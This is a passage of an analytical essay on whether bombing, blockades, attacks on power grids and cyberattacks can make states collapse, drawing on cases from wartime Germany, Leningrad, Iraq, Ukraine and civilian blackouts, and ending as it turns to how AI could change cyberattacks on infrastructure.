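One serious criticism of these studies concerns what counts as a success. Mueller (2007) notes that coercion usually combines several kinds of pressure, including military force, sanctions and politics, so an analyst has to decide how much of any concession to credit to the bombing. *Air Power Meets Clausewitz* goes further and challenges the premise of Pape's book, treating military coercion as a form of limited war. If that is right, it may make little sense to ask whether bombing works by itself, since bombing, like artillery, is only one part of a war.

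The selection of cases is also a problem. Attackers mostly bomb governments that have already refused a demand, so the samples overrepresent stubborn opponents. Governments that gave in at the first private warning may leave no trace in the records. In March 1939 Hermann Göring threatened to bomb Prague, and the Czech president signed away his country's independence that night without a raid. A list of bombing campaigns would omit this case, even though the threat worked. It worked at least partly because German troops were already crossing the border.

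The sample is also small. With 53 cases, chance alone could move a success rate of 36 per cent by about 13 points in either direction. A finding that civilian vulnerability has "no effect" therefore leaves room for a modest effect that is too small to detect in so few cases. The list ends in 1999, so it does not include the bombing of Iran in 2026.

The Survey's own evidence has a similar weakness. The German morale study found no further fall in morale in the most heavily bombed towns, but it also reported that people with low morale tended to leave those towns after the early raids. The interviewers in 1945 met the people who had stayed and asked about their wartime loyalties on behalf of an occupying army. In Japan, millions of evacuees spread despair to areas that had never been bombed, so comparing bombed and unbombed places understates bombing's effect on morale. The Japanese sample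 also excluded everyone who had served in the armed forces. That is reasonable for a study of civilian morale, but whether a government keeps control depends above all on its soldiers.

These flaws could hide a larger effect of bombing on how people felt, but they are much less likely to hide a revolution. Large-scale disobedience by German or Japanese civilians would have left evidence in police files, factory records and the memories of generals, and the Survey examined all of these.

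### How the cities came back

In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), the economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein used the bombing of Japan to study why cities are where they are. They reasoned that a destroyed city should grow back if its size depends on lasting advantages, such as a harbour or a plain, but that its place in the ranking should change for good if its size is an accident of history. They compared how much each city lost in relative size during the war with how fast it grew afterwards. Most returned to their old place in the distribution of city sizes within about 15 years.

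*A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* extended the analysis to 114 cities and eight manufacturing industries, and found that cities typically recovered their share of the country's manufacturing as well. Within Hiroshima, the pattern of busy and quiet districts came back within five years, according to Takeda and Yamagishi (2024), in *The economic dynamics of city structure*. Their model also had a stable outcome in which the old centre did not recover, so the return was not inevitable. But Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* reports that the Tokyo neighbourhoods that burned in 1945 were still slightly worse off decades later.

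This is good evidence that destroying cities, even on this scale, need not cause societal collapse. It is weaker evidence about whole countries, because Davis and Weinstein measured each city against the others, and a city could have regained its rank even if the country had shrunk by half. Japan as a whole did not shrink, but its cities recovered in peacetime, under a government that could still collect taxes, run railways and issue ration cards.

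## Blockades and hunger

A blockade causes hardship more directly than bombing does. The blockading power leaves farms and warehouses standing but stops ships, trains or lorries from bringing in more supplies, as in the blockade of Iran in 2026. It hopes that hungry people, or soldiers with hungry families, will turn on their government.

A blockade usually causes hunger slowly because countries hold stocks of food. Once imports stop, traders and officials draw these down, and the government normally starts rationing to make them last longer. Rationing also leaves food worth more than its official price, so farmers hold some back and sell it privately. From then on, who goes hungry depends largely on who has land, money or a job that comes with extra rations.

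### How long stocks last

Suppose a country's food stocks would cover *S* days of normal consumption, its own farms supply a share *d* of that consumption, and the government limits people to a share *r* of it. Each day people eat *r* and the farms replace *d*, so the stocks shrink by *r* − *d* days' worth and last *S*/(*r* − *d*) days. If the country has 60 days of stocks and its farms supply half of normal consumption, the stocks last 60/0.5 = 120 days without rationing, and 60/0.2 = 300 days if the government cuts consumption to 70 per cent of normal. If it can limit consumption to what the farms produce, the stocks never run out.

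When *r* is close to *d*, small changes in supply make a large difference to the answer. If smugglers and neutral traders bring in another tenth of normal consumption, the 300 days become 600. If farmers hide a fifth of their harvest, *d* drops to 0.4 and the 300 days become 200.

The formula leaves out distribution. An average ration of 70 per cent of normal could mean that half the people eat 90 per cent and the other half 50 per cent, and a broken railway can keep grain from reaching a city. The formula also treats home supply as fixed, but a war can take away the fertiliser, fuel, draught animals and workers that farms need.

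### Germany, 1914–19

Early in the First World War, in December 1914, a German commission found that the country imported about 20 per cent of its calories, according to the historian Alan Kramer's article *Naval Blockade of Germany* in the encyclopaedia 1914-1918-online. The commission concluded that Germany could "withstand a war lasting for many years". That looks right under the formula, since *d* was 0.8 and a ration of 80 per cent would have lasted indefinitely.

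At first, goods also reached Germany through neutral countries. Exports from New York to Germany fell by about 85 million dollars in the first year of the war, while exports to Denmark, Norway and Sweden rose by 84 million. The Allies gradually closed this route by limiting what the neutral countries could import, and American entry into the war in 1917 tightened the blockade further.

Germany's own farms were the bigger problem. Two-thirds of the men who worked in agriculture joined the army, which also took the horses, and the area planted with wheat and potatoes shrank by nearly a third. If all home-grown food had fallen by that much, *d* would have dropped from 0.8 to about 0.53. Chemists limited the shortage of fertiliser, and by the end of 1915 they had replaced enough of the lost Chilean nitrate to meet 70 per cent of farmers' demand for nitrogen. Kramer concludes that causes inside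 Germany probably reduced the food supply more than Allied economic warfare did. He points to Russia, which exported food on a large scale before the war but had critical shortages in its cities by 1916 because its railways and rationing failed.

Germany's rationing also partly failed. When officials set maximum prices, farmers kept food off the legal market. Howard's *The Social and Political Consequences of the Allied Food Blockade of Germany* cites estimates that black markets eventually handled between a third and a half of all meat, eggs and fruit, at up to ten times pre-war prices. In the second half of 1918, the official ration provided 48 per cent of pre-war bread consumption, 12 per cent of meat and 7 per cent of fats. Ordinary consumers, mostly in the towns, ate 145 grams of meat a day in 1914 and 28 by 1918, while farming households went from 60 grams to 90. Soldiers' meat fell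 by more than half to 127 grams, still over four times what an ordinary consumer got.

Estimates of the deaths differ partly because of influenza and partly because of politics. Germany's health office published a figure of 763,000 in December 1918, while the country was campaigning for the Allies to lift the blockade. The office had extrapolated deaths in the second half of that year from the first. A German study in 1928 estimated 424,000 and counted some 200,000 influenza deaths separately. Howard gets about 474,000 by comparing civilian deaths from 1914 to 1919 with the 1913 level, and attributes very few of them to influenza. That is hard to accept, because monthly civilian deaths reached 191,000 in October 1918, against an average of 79,000 in 1913, just as the deadliest wave of the pandemic was crossing Europe. Hunger surely made some people more likely to die of influenza, so there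 may be no clean way to separate the two causes. The two best-known figures amount to 0.7 and 1.2 per cent of the population.

Hunger did cause unrest, including strikes over food and conditions in the summer of 1917 and in January 1918. But the worst season was the "turnip winter" of 1916–17, when the potato crop failed, and the monarchy survived it by nearly two years. It fell in November 1918, when the food supply was somewhat better and the army had lost the war. The country still had food. Howard estimates that soldiers' councils, the committees that took over from officers as the army dissolved, handed out about a million tons from army depots and landowners' barns.

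### Britain's better luck

Germany also tried to blockade Britain. In late 1916 the chief of its naval staff, Henning von Holtzendorff, calculated that if submarines sank 600,000 tons of shipping a month, Britain would face food shortages and riots and ask for peace within about five months. The submarines sank an average of 630,000 tons a month for the first four months of the campaign, but the riots and the request for peace never came. The British navy put merchant ships into escorted convoys, the government rationed food, and farmers ploughed up more land for grain and potatoes.

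The same thing happened on a larger scale in the Second World War. Harrison and Voth report that Britain had previously bought more than three-quarters of its wheat, fats, cheese and sugar abroad, and that by 1942 it was importing food at half the rate of the war's first months. Calories per person hardly changed. Britain had been using a lot of land and shipping to produce meat and other foods it could do without, and people ate more bread and potatoes instead, which the government did not ration during the war. Rich countries have a food reserve beyond what they store, because people can eat grain that would otherwise feed pigs. Harrison and Voth think poorer countries failed to feed themselves because they had less of this reserve, or because their markets were too poorly connected to move food around.

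### Leningrad

Nazi leaders remembered 1918 and planned to feed Germany at the expense of the Soviet population. In September 1941 their armies cut the land routes into Leningrad and set out to starve the city.

Almost nothing grew inside the ring, so *d* was close to zero. An inventory in mid-September found enough flour for about 35 days at the rate the city was then using it. At half that rate it would have lasted 70 days, until late November. The bread ration reached its lowest point on 20 November, at 250 grams a day for workers and 125 for office staff, dependants and children. The dates match partly by luck, since boats were still bringing some food across Lake Ladoga and officials cut the ration in several steps.

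City undertakers had buried 3,688 people in July. According to Hass and Lomagin, in *Seeing like a Starving State*, they buried 11,401 in November and about 1,400 a day in December. The History Reader's *Siege of Leningrad* puts the final toll at 700,000 to 800,000, a quarter to a third of the people in the city when the siege began, and Bidlack and Lomagin (2012) put it close to a million. The records are poor because families hid their dead in frozen rooms to keep using the ration cards, and some housing officials did the same for profit. Factory directors also inflated their lists of workers. In January 1942 a party leader complained that the city had issued only 15,000 fewer cards than in December, although at least 100,000 people had died or left.

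People still needed the rationing system they were cheating. Officials kept printing ration cards, and bakeries kept honouring them. In December the city sent two extra clerks to each registry office because the queue for death certificates had grown too long. *Making Peace with War* (Hass and Lomagin, 2020) describes how the secret police kept hunting for traitors, but the theft and resale of food became at least as important to them. Trucks brought supplies across the frozen lake, and on 25 December the bread ration rose.

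Many people were resentful, and EHNE, an encyclopaedia of European history, mentions rumours about how well the city's leaders were eating. The resentment never became a revolt. Starving people had little strength, the police were ruthless, and anyone who wanted to surrender faced a German army that meant them to die. A government without such a police force, or facing a less murderous enemy, might have had more trouble.

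### Japan and Biafra

In March 1945 the United States began Operation Starvation, dropping mines into Japan's harbours and straits. Bombers laid about 12,000 mines, which sank or damaged some 670 ships, and the United States lost only 15 aircraft. The operation was very effective against shipping, but its separate effect on hunger is harder to judge because submarines had already sunk most of the merchant fleet. In July the Japanese government cut the staple ration by a tenth, and a month later it surrendered with its authority intact. The big food protest came after the surrender, in May 1946, when rations were arriving late and the wartime police were gone. About 250,000 people gathered outside the Imperial Palace to demand food.

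Biafra, the south-eastern part of Nigeria that declared independence in May 1967, had a much weaker state. The Nigerian government blockaded it from the start, and federal troops cut it off from the sea when they took Port Harcourt a year later. Refugees crowded into a shrinking enclave that had lost its usual protein, which came from Norwegian dried fish and cattle from the north. Estimates of the dead, many of them children, run from about half a million to three million because nobody kept reliable records and even the pre-war population was disputed.

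Biafra's government fought on for 20 months after losing the port. Many Biafrans believed, with reason, that defeat meant massacre, since mobs had killed thousands of Igbo people, Biafra's largest group, in northern Nigeria in 1966. Charities flew in food at night. By late 1969 the soldiers were hungry too and many were leaving their units, and when federal forces attacked that December the front broke within weeks. This is the clearest case here of hunger weakening an army from within, but Biafra's defeat took both well over a year of famine and an invading army.

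### What a ration card does for a government

The sanctions on Iraq are the longest test. In August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the United Nations banned nearly all trade with Iraq, which imported roughly 70 per cent of its food. The ban had exemptions for food, but Iraq could no longer sell the oil that paid for it. Within weeks the government introduced a monthly basket of flour, rice, cooking oil and sugar, which local shopkeepers sold to registered families for almost nothing. The government cut the basket to about 1,100 calories a day in 1994. The basket rose to over 2,000 calories after the UN let Iraq sell oil to buy food, in a programme that reached the shops in 1997.

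Iraq's poverty is not in doubt, but the number of deaths is still disputed. A 1999 survey for UNICEF, the UN children's agency, implied that about half a million more young children had died than if earlier trends had continued. Later surveys found no such jump, and in 2017 the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded that the Iraqi government had rigged the 1999 data.

Saddam Hussein stayed in power through nearly thirteen years of sanctions, until an invasion removed him. Food rationing helped him do so. By the late 1990s about 60 per cent of Iraqis depended on the ration, and the state had an address list of nearly every household and could decide which of them ate. Human rights investigators reported that it took ration cards away from the families of army deserters. The shopkeepers who distributed the food depended on the system for their business. The government could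 also easily blame the hunger on foreigners, since they had imposed the sanctions.

Fair rationing can win loyalty more gently, as it seems to have done in Britain. Either way, the government has to supply the food. A German family in 1918 had less reason to be grateful to its government when the butcher had no meat to fill its ration card and nearby farmers were eating more meat than before the war.

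### Nine meals from anarchy

According to a popular saying, any society is a few missed meals from anarchy. Popik, in *Every nation is about nine meals away from a revolution*, traces it to an 1896 Denver newspaper and to the journalist Alfred Henry Lewis, who repeated it in 1906. Later writers credited Trotsky or the Romans, and the number of meals has varied from two to nine.

Nine meals is three days' food. In Leningrad, the daily ration of 125 grams of bread provided less than 300 calories. Someone living on it alone missed the equivalent of about ninety meals in the five weeks before the ration rose. An American magazine writer argued more plausibly in 1945 that people who miss nine meals and then get a bare subsistence diet become inert. In an experiment in Minnesota in 1944–45, 36 volunteers lived on about half their normal food for 24 weeks. They became listless and withdrawn, and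 thought about little except food.

People have often rioted over food before hunger weakened them. In the summer of 1918 the price of rice in Japan roughly doubled, and more than a million people joined protests and attacks on merchants over about two months. Most were nowhere near starvation, but they were angry that warehouses held rice they could not afford. The prime minister resigned, but the troops obeyed orders and the state carried on. The German strikers, and the Russians whose bread protests opened the revolution of 1917, were also angry about food that existed but was out of their reach. In Russia, however, soldiers in the capital stopped obeying orders.

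These governments faced shortages that built up over weeks at least, which gave officials time to count the flour and print ration cards. A cyberattack that shut down payments, warehouses and delivery systems would leave a government much less time, and the systems it needed for rationing might fail too. But the country would still have its harvest and stocks, and the urgent problem would be getting them to people with trucks, soldiers and paper lists.

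## Physical attacks on power grids

Filling stations need electricity to pump diesel for trucks. Water, phones, heating and card payments depend on it too, so a power grid is the obvious target for anyone who wants to stop many services at once. Air forces have bombed the grids of North Korea, North Vietnam, Iraq, Serbia and Ukraine, among others. Cities in Iraq, Serbia and Ukraine could hardly function without electricity.

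### How a grid fails and restarts

A grid stores very little of what it delivers, so power stations must generate as much as customers are using at every moment. If they fall short, the generators slow down and automatic switches disconnect whole districts to keep the rest of the grid running. If that isn't enough, power stations shut down to protect their machinery, which worsens the shortage, and the failure can spread across a country in seconds.

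Large transformers are also hard to replace. Electricity travels long distances at high voltage because less of it is lost on the way. Carrying the same power at ten times the voltage cuts the loss in a line to a hundredth. Transformers raise the voltage at the power station and lower it again near the customers. The largest weigh several hundred tonnes. Manufacturers build most of them to order, and a utility that orders one now may wait two to four years.

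A blackout that damages no equipment is a much smaller problem. Most power stations need electricity to start, so operators begin with the few that can start alone, usually hydroelectric dams or gas turbines, or import power from a neighbouring country. They power up one line, then another power station, then a town, adding customers in small blocks to keep supply and demand matched. In the Iberian blackout of April 2025, voltage on the Spanish network rose too high and power stations disconnected one after another. Spain lost about 15 gigawatts, about 60 per cent of what it was using, within five seconds. Operators could restore the supply overnight because the equipment was intact.

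When equipment is missing for months, operators ration power by cutting off districts in turn and exempting places such as hospitals and waterworks. If a country can supply 12 gigawatts and people want 17 all day, operators must cut 29 per cent of demand, or about 7 hours a day for each customer. If they exempt customers who use a third of the power, everyone else loses about 10 and a half hours. South Africa, which was not at war, rationed power on more than 300 days in 2023. Its governing party lost its majority at the 2024 election but stayed in office in a coalition.

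### What stops, and when

Lifts, traffic lights, most filling stations and many card terminals stop at once when the power fails. So does the water supply to the upper floors of tall buildings, which depends on electric pumps in the building. Mobile phone masts typically have batteries for two to eight hours, while the main telephone exchanges have generators and fuel for a day or several days. Many towns keep about a day's water in tanks and towers. Sewage pumping stations without generators start to overflow within hours. Hospital generators start in seconds and usually have fuel for two to four days. These figures are typical of rich countries but vary a lot from place to place.

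Most of the longer-lasting backups burn diesel, and by the third or fourth day hospitals, waterworks and phone companies all want deliveries from the same depots. Those depots need electricity to load the tankers. A government can keep essential services going for much longer than their own tanks would last by getting generators to the depots and deciding who receives fuel first. Otherwise, several services could fail in the same week.

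### Damage against repair

The balance between attack and repair that held down the Leuna oil plant in 1944 applies to grids too. If each week an attacker disables a share *a* of working capacity and crews repair a share *r* of broken capacity, the share of capacity that is out settles at *a*/(*a* + *r*). The figures below are for a hypothetical grid and show how quickly an outage reaches that level.

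| Share of capacity out of service | After 1 week | After 4 weeks | After 12 weeks | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker disables 10% a week, crews repair 20% | 10% | 25% | 33% | 33% |
| Attacker disables 40% a week, crews repair 10% | 40% | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| One strike disables 80%, crews repair 20% a week | 64% | 33% | 5% | 0% |
| One strike disables 80%, crews repair 10% a week | 72% | 52% | 23% | 0% |

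If crews repair a fifth of the damage each week, an attacker who disables 10 per cent a week has 28 per cent of the grid out after five weeks. An attacker who disables 80 per cent on the first day and then stops has 26 per cent out at that point. In the long run only the ratio of the attack rate *a* to the repair rate *r* matters, so doubling the repair rate helps as much as halving the attack rate.

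The exception is a single strike that destroys equipment nobody can replace. If crews could repair only 1 per cent of the remaining damage each week, the 80 per cent strike would leave 71 per cent out after twelve weeks and nearly half out after a year. Anyone who predicts that one AI-enabled strike would bring down a country has to assume repairs about that slow, and therefore physical destruction on a very large scale.

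The model leaves out demand. A country with twice the capacity it needs can lose a third of it and still supply everybody. The model also holds *r* constant, although crews make the easiest repairs first and use up spare parts.

### Ukraine since 2022

Ukraine had a great deal of spare capacity when Russia invaded. The International Energy Agency puts its dispatchable capacity, meaning plant that operators can turn up on demand, at roughly 38 gigawatts before the invasion, and its peak demand in the winter of 2023–24 at 18 gigawatts. Because of this surplus, the shortage became severe only after Russia had taken half of the capacity, leaving about 19 gigawatts. Part of the loss was the 6-gigawatt Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which Russian ground troops captured.

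Hackers cut power in parts of Ukraine for a few hours in 2015 and again in 2016. Russia's missile campaign against the grid began on 10 October 2022, and *The War on the Grid* (Global Rift, 2026) follows it through to this autumn. *Electricity and gas supply in Ukraine* (Carr, Kalynych and colleagues, 2026) explains how Russia changed its targets each winter. It began with high-voltage substations and moved on to power stations, which take longer and cost more to restore. In the fourth winter it added gas production, heating plants and local substations.

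The attacks on power stations did the most damage. By June 2024, about 73 per cent of Ukraine's thermal generating units were out of operation. The IEA reported that total dispatchable capacity fell to 12 gigawatts and that the worst-hit regions had electricity for only a few hours a day. Crews restored 3 gigawatts by the end of the year, and by mid-2025 Ukraine was exporting power again.

Last winter was worse for Ukraine. The UN Human Rights Office's *UN report details increase in civilian deaths* (2026) counts at least 423 attacks on electricity facilities and 74 on heating plants between October 2025 and March 2026. It was the coldest winter since 2010, with temperatures below −20°C. The office's *Attacks against Ukraine’s energy infrastructure and update on the human rights situation* (2026) reports that people at times had electricity for only a couple of hours a day, and that many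 lost heating and hot water for weeks. Schools closed, health care suffered and some people left their homes.

Yet those hundreds of attacks caused a surprisingly small net loss of capacity. Ukraine's energy minister puts capacity at 12 gigawatts, down from 14 before the barrage began in September 2025, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia will try and destroy the rest of Ukraine's power generation capacity*. Crews restored about 1.4 gigawatts between December and January alone, net of new damage. The totals use different definitions, so the comparison is rough, but capacity in 2026 is close to its level after the spring 2024 attacks. Damage and repair have nearly cancelled out over two years, leaving capacity about 5 gigawatts short of peak winter demand.

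The repairs depend on preparation and foreign help. According to the Razumkov Centre (2026), a Kyiv think tank, officials credit stocks of equipment for rapid repairs, physical protection around key sites, 762 megawatts of new gas-fired plant, and purchases through the Ukraine Energy Support Fund, which foreign donors finance. Lithuania sent Ukraine an entire closed power station. bne IntelliNews reports in *Ukraine's wartime grid offers ten lessons in energy resilience, IEA says* that crews with spare parts can restore a damaged substation or line within days instead of months. Ukraine's grid is also synchronised with the rest of Europe's, so it can import up to about 2 gigawatts, though it doesn't always use this capacity. On 13 January 2026, more than a gigawatt went unused for eight hours, even though power cuts of about ten hours were planned across the country. Carr and colleagues suggest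 price caps and weak links inside Ukraine as likely reasons. An attack that also hit Ukraine's neighbours would remove much of this help.

Russia has been trying to slow repairs. Mukhina (2026) reported in November, in *Russia is trying to break Ukraine’s power grid before winter*, that repeat strikes now damage equipment before crews can finish fixing it. The energy minister says Russia also targets the crews, according to Vivdych (2026) in *Fix it, get hit again*. On 4 December Ukraine's grid operator extended round-the-clock outage schedules to most regions. The think tank DiXi Group expects 11 to 12 per cent of demand to go unmet until the end of March even without major new strikes, and a shortage of 6.7 gigawatts at peak hours, according to Izvestia Ukraine's *Погодинні відключення світла в Україні триватимуть до кінця березня 2027 року* (2026). The head of parliament's energy committee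 instead expects a surplus by March or April.

The Ukrainian state has kept working through the power cuts. In November 2025, as the cuts lengthened, anti-corruption investigators exposed an alleged kickback scheme worth about $100 million in the energy sector, and the government dismissed its energy and justice ministers. A collapsing state would be unlikely to investigate its own power company. The army is under greater strain. In January 2026 the incoming defence minister told parliament that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave. Most accounts blame exhaustion, long service and bad commanders far more than power cuts at home, and the army still follows orders and holds the front.

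The public has not given in either. *Russian strikes on Ukraine, Ukrainian strikes on Russian oil refineries* (Grushetskyi, 2026) reports an October telephone poll of 828 people, in which 76 per cent wanted to continue armed resistance even if Russia tried to leave people without electricity, heat and sewerage for the winter. The figure was 84 per cent in Kyiv and 58 per cent in the east. *Opinions and views of Ukrainians on issues of war and peace* (Grushetskyi, 2026) gives results for a related question at the start of December, when the power cuts were under way. The share ready to endure the war for as long as necessary had fallen from 62–63 per cent to 55, mostly because more people were unsure. That drop is a little larger than chance would usually produce. In the same poll, 61 per cent flatly refused to trade the rest of Donbas for security guarantees, the same share as in October.

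Polls like these miss the millions who have left the country, and some people may not want to tell a stranger on the phone that they would surrender. Ukrainians also know who is causing their blackouts and what defeat would mean. If it weren't clear who had caused a blackout, people might blame their own government.

### Iraq in 1991 and Serbia in 1999

American-led air forces attacked Iraq's grid from the first night of the Gulf War in January 1991. Harvard researchers who toured the country that spring reported that electricity output had dropped to about 4 per cent of its pre-war level by the end of the 43-day war and recovered to around a fifth by May. Iraqi engineers restored much of the grid within about a year, despite the trade embargo, partly by stripping wrecked plants for parts.

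Most of the deaths in Iraq came after the bombing, through contaminated water. Without electricity, pumps and treatment plants stopped, and untreated sewage ran into rivers that people downstream drank from. Alberto Ascherio and colleagues surveyed households with more than 16,000 children and estimated in 1992 that about 47,000 more children under five than expected had died in the first eight months of 1991. The demographer Beth Osborne Daponte later estimated that the war's effects on health killed about 111,000 people that year, while the fighting directly killed about 3,500 civilians. Iraq was also under embargo at the time, and it went through armed revolts and the flight of more than a million refugees, so neither study shows how many of the dead would have lived if the power had stayed on.

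Iraq's loss of electricity did not get Saddam Hussein's army out of Kuwait. He offered a conditional withdrawal after a month of bombing, but ordered his troops out only after the ground offensive had begun. In March, his government lost control of much of Iraq. Defeated soldiers retreating from Kuwait started a revolt in Basra, which spread through the Shia south and the Kurdish north, where people had long-standing reasons to hate the regime. Rebels soon held 14 of the 18 provinces. The blackout was probably not the main cause, since Baghdad had also lost its power and water and stayed quiet. The Republican Guard, the regime's best-equipped troops, remained loyal and crushed the revolt within about a month.

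NATO began attacking Serbia's grid late in its 1999 campaign. On 2 May its aircraft short-circuited power lines and blacked out some 70 per cent of the country, but crews restored most of the supply within a day or so. In late May NATO bombed the grid with explosives, causing longer outages that cut off much of Belgrade's water. Milošević accepted terms on 3 June. Serbia had no wave of deaths like Iraq's, probably because its outages lasted days instead of months and the war ended soon afterwards.

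In a 2001 RAND study, Stephen Hosmer argued that the attacks on infrastructure, and the fear of much heavier ones, were the main reason Milošević settled. Others give more weight to Russia's decision to stop backing him, or to NATO's growing talk of a ground invasion. All three pressures peaked within the same few weeks. Serbia is still the best evidence that attacks on a grid can coerce a government, but its withdrawal from Kosovo was orderly. Some 40,000 soldiers and police obeyed orders to leave and were out in eleven days.

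### Blackouts without an attacker

Accidents and storms show more clearly than wars how people behave when the power goes off, because fear, patriotism and secret police also influence people in wartime.

*Lights Out*, by the insurance researcher Tom Johansmeyer (2025), examines whether power outages cause unrest, mainly using American cases. In August 2003, some 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. New Yorkers, who were without it for about 29 hours, held street parties and bought cheap food from restaurants that had no refrigeration. Hurricane Ida in 2021 cut off power to more than a million Louisiana households in extreme heat, many of them for over a week. More than 80 people died, but there was no unrest. The American insurance industry's catastrophe database, which goes back to 1949, contains no case of civil unrest set off by a natural disaster.

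Johansmeyer thinks that unrest needs older grievances, and that unrest before a disaster is the best predictor of unrest after it. He counts 22 cases of unrest after disasters worldwide since 1970, while two other studies found 176 and 225. Much of that gap must come from definitions, since he counts only violence or unrest that is overtly political. Read strictly, his definition would exclude looting, which was a large part of what his insurance colleagues were worried about. In all his cases, the surrounding areas were also intact and sent help, which makes the cases mild.

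The main counterexample is New York in July 1977, when lightning and operators' mistakes blacked out the city for about 25 hours. People looted or damaged some 1,600 shops and set more than 1,000 fires, and police arrested about 3,800. By one estimate the unrest accounted for up to 80 per cent of the economic damage. New York had stayed calm through a similar blackout on a cool November evening in 1965. The 1977 blackout began on a hot night, after the city had nearly gone bankrupt and laid off thousands of police officers, and when unemployment in the poorest districts was very high. Robert Curvin and Bruce Porter found in *Blackout Looting!* (1979) that experienced thieves started within minutes, teenagers followed, and neighbours who would not normally steal joined in later. The looting ended within about a day. The mayor never lost command of the police, and the city held an ordinary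 election that autumn.

The Iberian blackout of 2025 was one of the calmer ones. People directed traffic, queued for battery radios and sat outside bars, and the police reported little trouble. Officials linked a handful of deaths to the outage, some of them from generator fumes. But the power was out for less than a day, so hardly anyone ran out of supplies.

Puerto Rico's blackout lasted much longer. Hurricane Maria destroyed most of the island's grid in September 2017, and the last customers got power back almost eleven months later. A Harvard-led survey of 3,299 households found that they averaged 84 days without electricity by the end of the year. The official death toll stayed at 64 for months, until a George Washington University study estimated 2,975 excess deaths over six months and the government adopted that figure. The Harvard survey estimated 4,645 by the end of December, with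 a margin of error from about 800 to 8,500. About a third of the deaths in that survey followed delayed or interrupted medical care.

The island's police and courts kept functioning, with a great deal of federal help, and well over 100,000 people moved to the mainland. Almost two years after the storm, a leak of the governor's private messages, in which his circle joked about the hurricane's dead, set off huge protests that forced him to resign. Anger over the blackout contributed to his fall, but he resigned after power had been restored, and his successor took over an intact administration.

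### Panic and looting

Sociologists have studied behaviour in disasters since the 1950s, many of them at the Disaster Research Center, which E. L. Quarantelli and colleagues founded at Ohio State University in 1963. In their fieldwork, they repeatedly found that panic was rare. People tend to flee blindly only when they think they are trapped and the way out is closing. Far more often, they look for their families, check on neighbours and dig for survivors. Looting after natural disasters was also uncommon, and looters usually acted alone and in secret.

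Officials expect public disorder, and that expectation can do harm. Lee Clarke and Caron Chess coined the term "elite panic" for leaders who fear the public more than the disaster. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, officials repeated false stories of mass murder among the evacuees, and the mayor ordered police to stop rescuing people and go after looters. Kathleen Tierney and colleagues found in 2006 that the reports of looting and violence had been greatly exaggerated. The behaviour of the police was more worrying. The force investigated about 250 officers, roughly 15 per cent of the total, for leaving their posts, and many of them had lost their own homes.

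Quarantelli also studied an exception. After Hurricane Hugo wrecked St Croix, in the US Virgin Islands, in September 1989, people from every social class looted shops openly and on a large scale, and some police officers joined in. Before the storm, the island already had high inequality, a lot of petty crime and a corrupt police force. The US government sent more than a thousand soldiers and federal officers, and the looting stopped. If a whole country lost power and its police were deserting, its government would have to use its own soldiers to restore order.

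## Cyberattacks on infrastructure and what AI changes

Hackers have mostly switched equipment off, while bombs and hurricanes break equipment that crews then have to replace. On 23 December 2015, hackers took over control-room computers at three regional power companies in Ukraine and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations and closed the circuit breakers by hand, and everyone had power again within about six hours. Western governments attribute the attack to a unit of Russian military intelligence. The hackers had spent months inside the companies' computer networks. They also wiped computers and disabled some of the links between control rooms and substations, so the companies ran parts of their grids by hand for months.

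A year later the same unit blacked out part of Kyiv for a little over an hour. Joe Slowik, a security analyst, argued in 2019 that it had meant to do much worse. He thought the hackers had also tried to disable the devices that protect power lines, so that engineers would wreck equipment as they hurried to restore the supply. Mistakes in the code made that part fail, and if Slowik is right, they are a large part of the reason the blackout was short.

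The unit released NotPetya in June 2017, hiding it in an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian firms used. The program spread by itself and wiped computers at Ukrainian banks and ministries and at large companies abroad. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, lost almost its whole network. Technicians reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days while other staff booked cargo with paper forms and private messaging apps. The company's chairman said it handled only about 20 per cent less cargo during that time. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion.

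In May 2021 criminals locked computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company itself shut down the pipeline and restarted it after five days. Thousands of filling stations ran dry, including some in parts of Florida that get most of their fuel by ship, partly because drivers rushed to fill up.

The widest disruption was an accident on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers at airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines one at a time. About 97 per cent were running again within six days.

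A few attacks have caused much longer disruptions. In April 2022 criminals hacked Costa Rica's finance ministry, and its tax and customs platforms stayed offline for about two months. Customs officers went back to paper, and importers lost a lot of money. The president declared a national emergency, but the government stayed in charge throughout.

### Why most of the effects were short

Repairs are quick when the machinery is intact and a crew only needs to close a switch or reinstall software. In the model of damage against repair, an attacker must then keep causing damage as fast as crews repair it.

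Ukrainian power companies restored electricity by hand after the 2015 cyberattack, but companies can lose the ability to do this. *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026), a Small Wars Journal essay by the retired American officer George Franco, suggests that Colonial Pipeline's key lapse was having no adequate plan for shutting down and restarting manually. The Ukrainian companies still had manual switches and staff who knew how to use them, and a more automated company might have too few of both.

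Hackers also have to study each target separately, because each power company has bought its own mixture of equipment over decades. Stuxnet, the program the United States and Israel used to attack Iran's nuclear centrifuges in 2009, took years to prepare, and its makers tested it on a physical replica of the plant, according to the Financial Times article *The AI cyber threat is already here* (Wilson, 2026).

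Backups help only if they survive the attack. Maersk had copies of most of its data, but NotPetya wiped nearly every copy of the directory that controlled access to its network. Technicians found one surviving copy in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the office offline before the malware arrived.

Finally, an attack reveals the weakness it uses. The software's maker issues a fix, and once customers install it, the next attacker needs a new way in. This protects only the customers who install the fix. The WannaCry worm spread in May 2017 through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier.

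All of this made attacks expensive in skilled labour, which is the thing AI agents can supply.

### The cyber-doom argument

The comparison between hacking and bombing is at least fifteen years old. *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (Lawson, 2011) collected "cyber-doom scenarios", in which an attack on infrastructure leads to economic, social or even civilisational collapse. In 1994 the futurist Alvin Toffler quoted a former intelligence official who said he could shut down America with 20 people and a million dollars. In 2010 Richard Clarke, a former White House official, and Robert Knake described an attack that wrecked or disrupted all American infrastructure in fifteen minutes.

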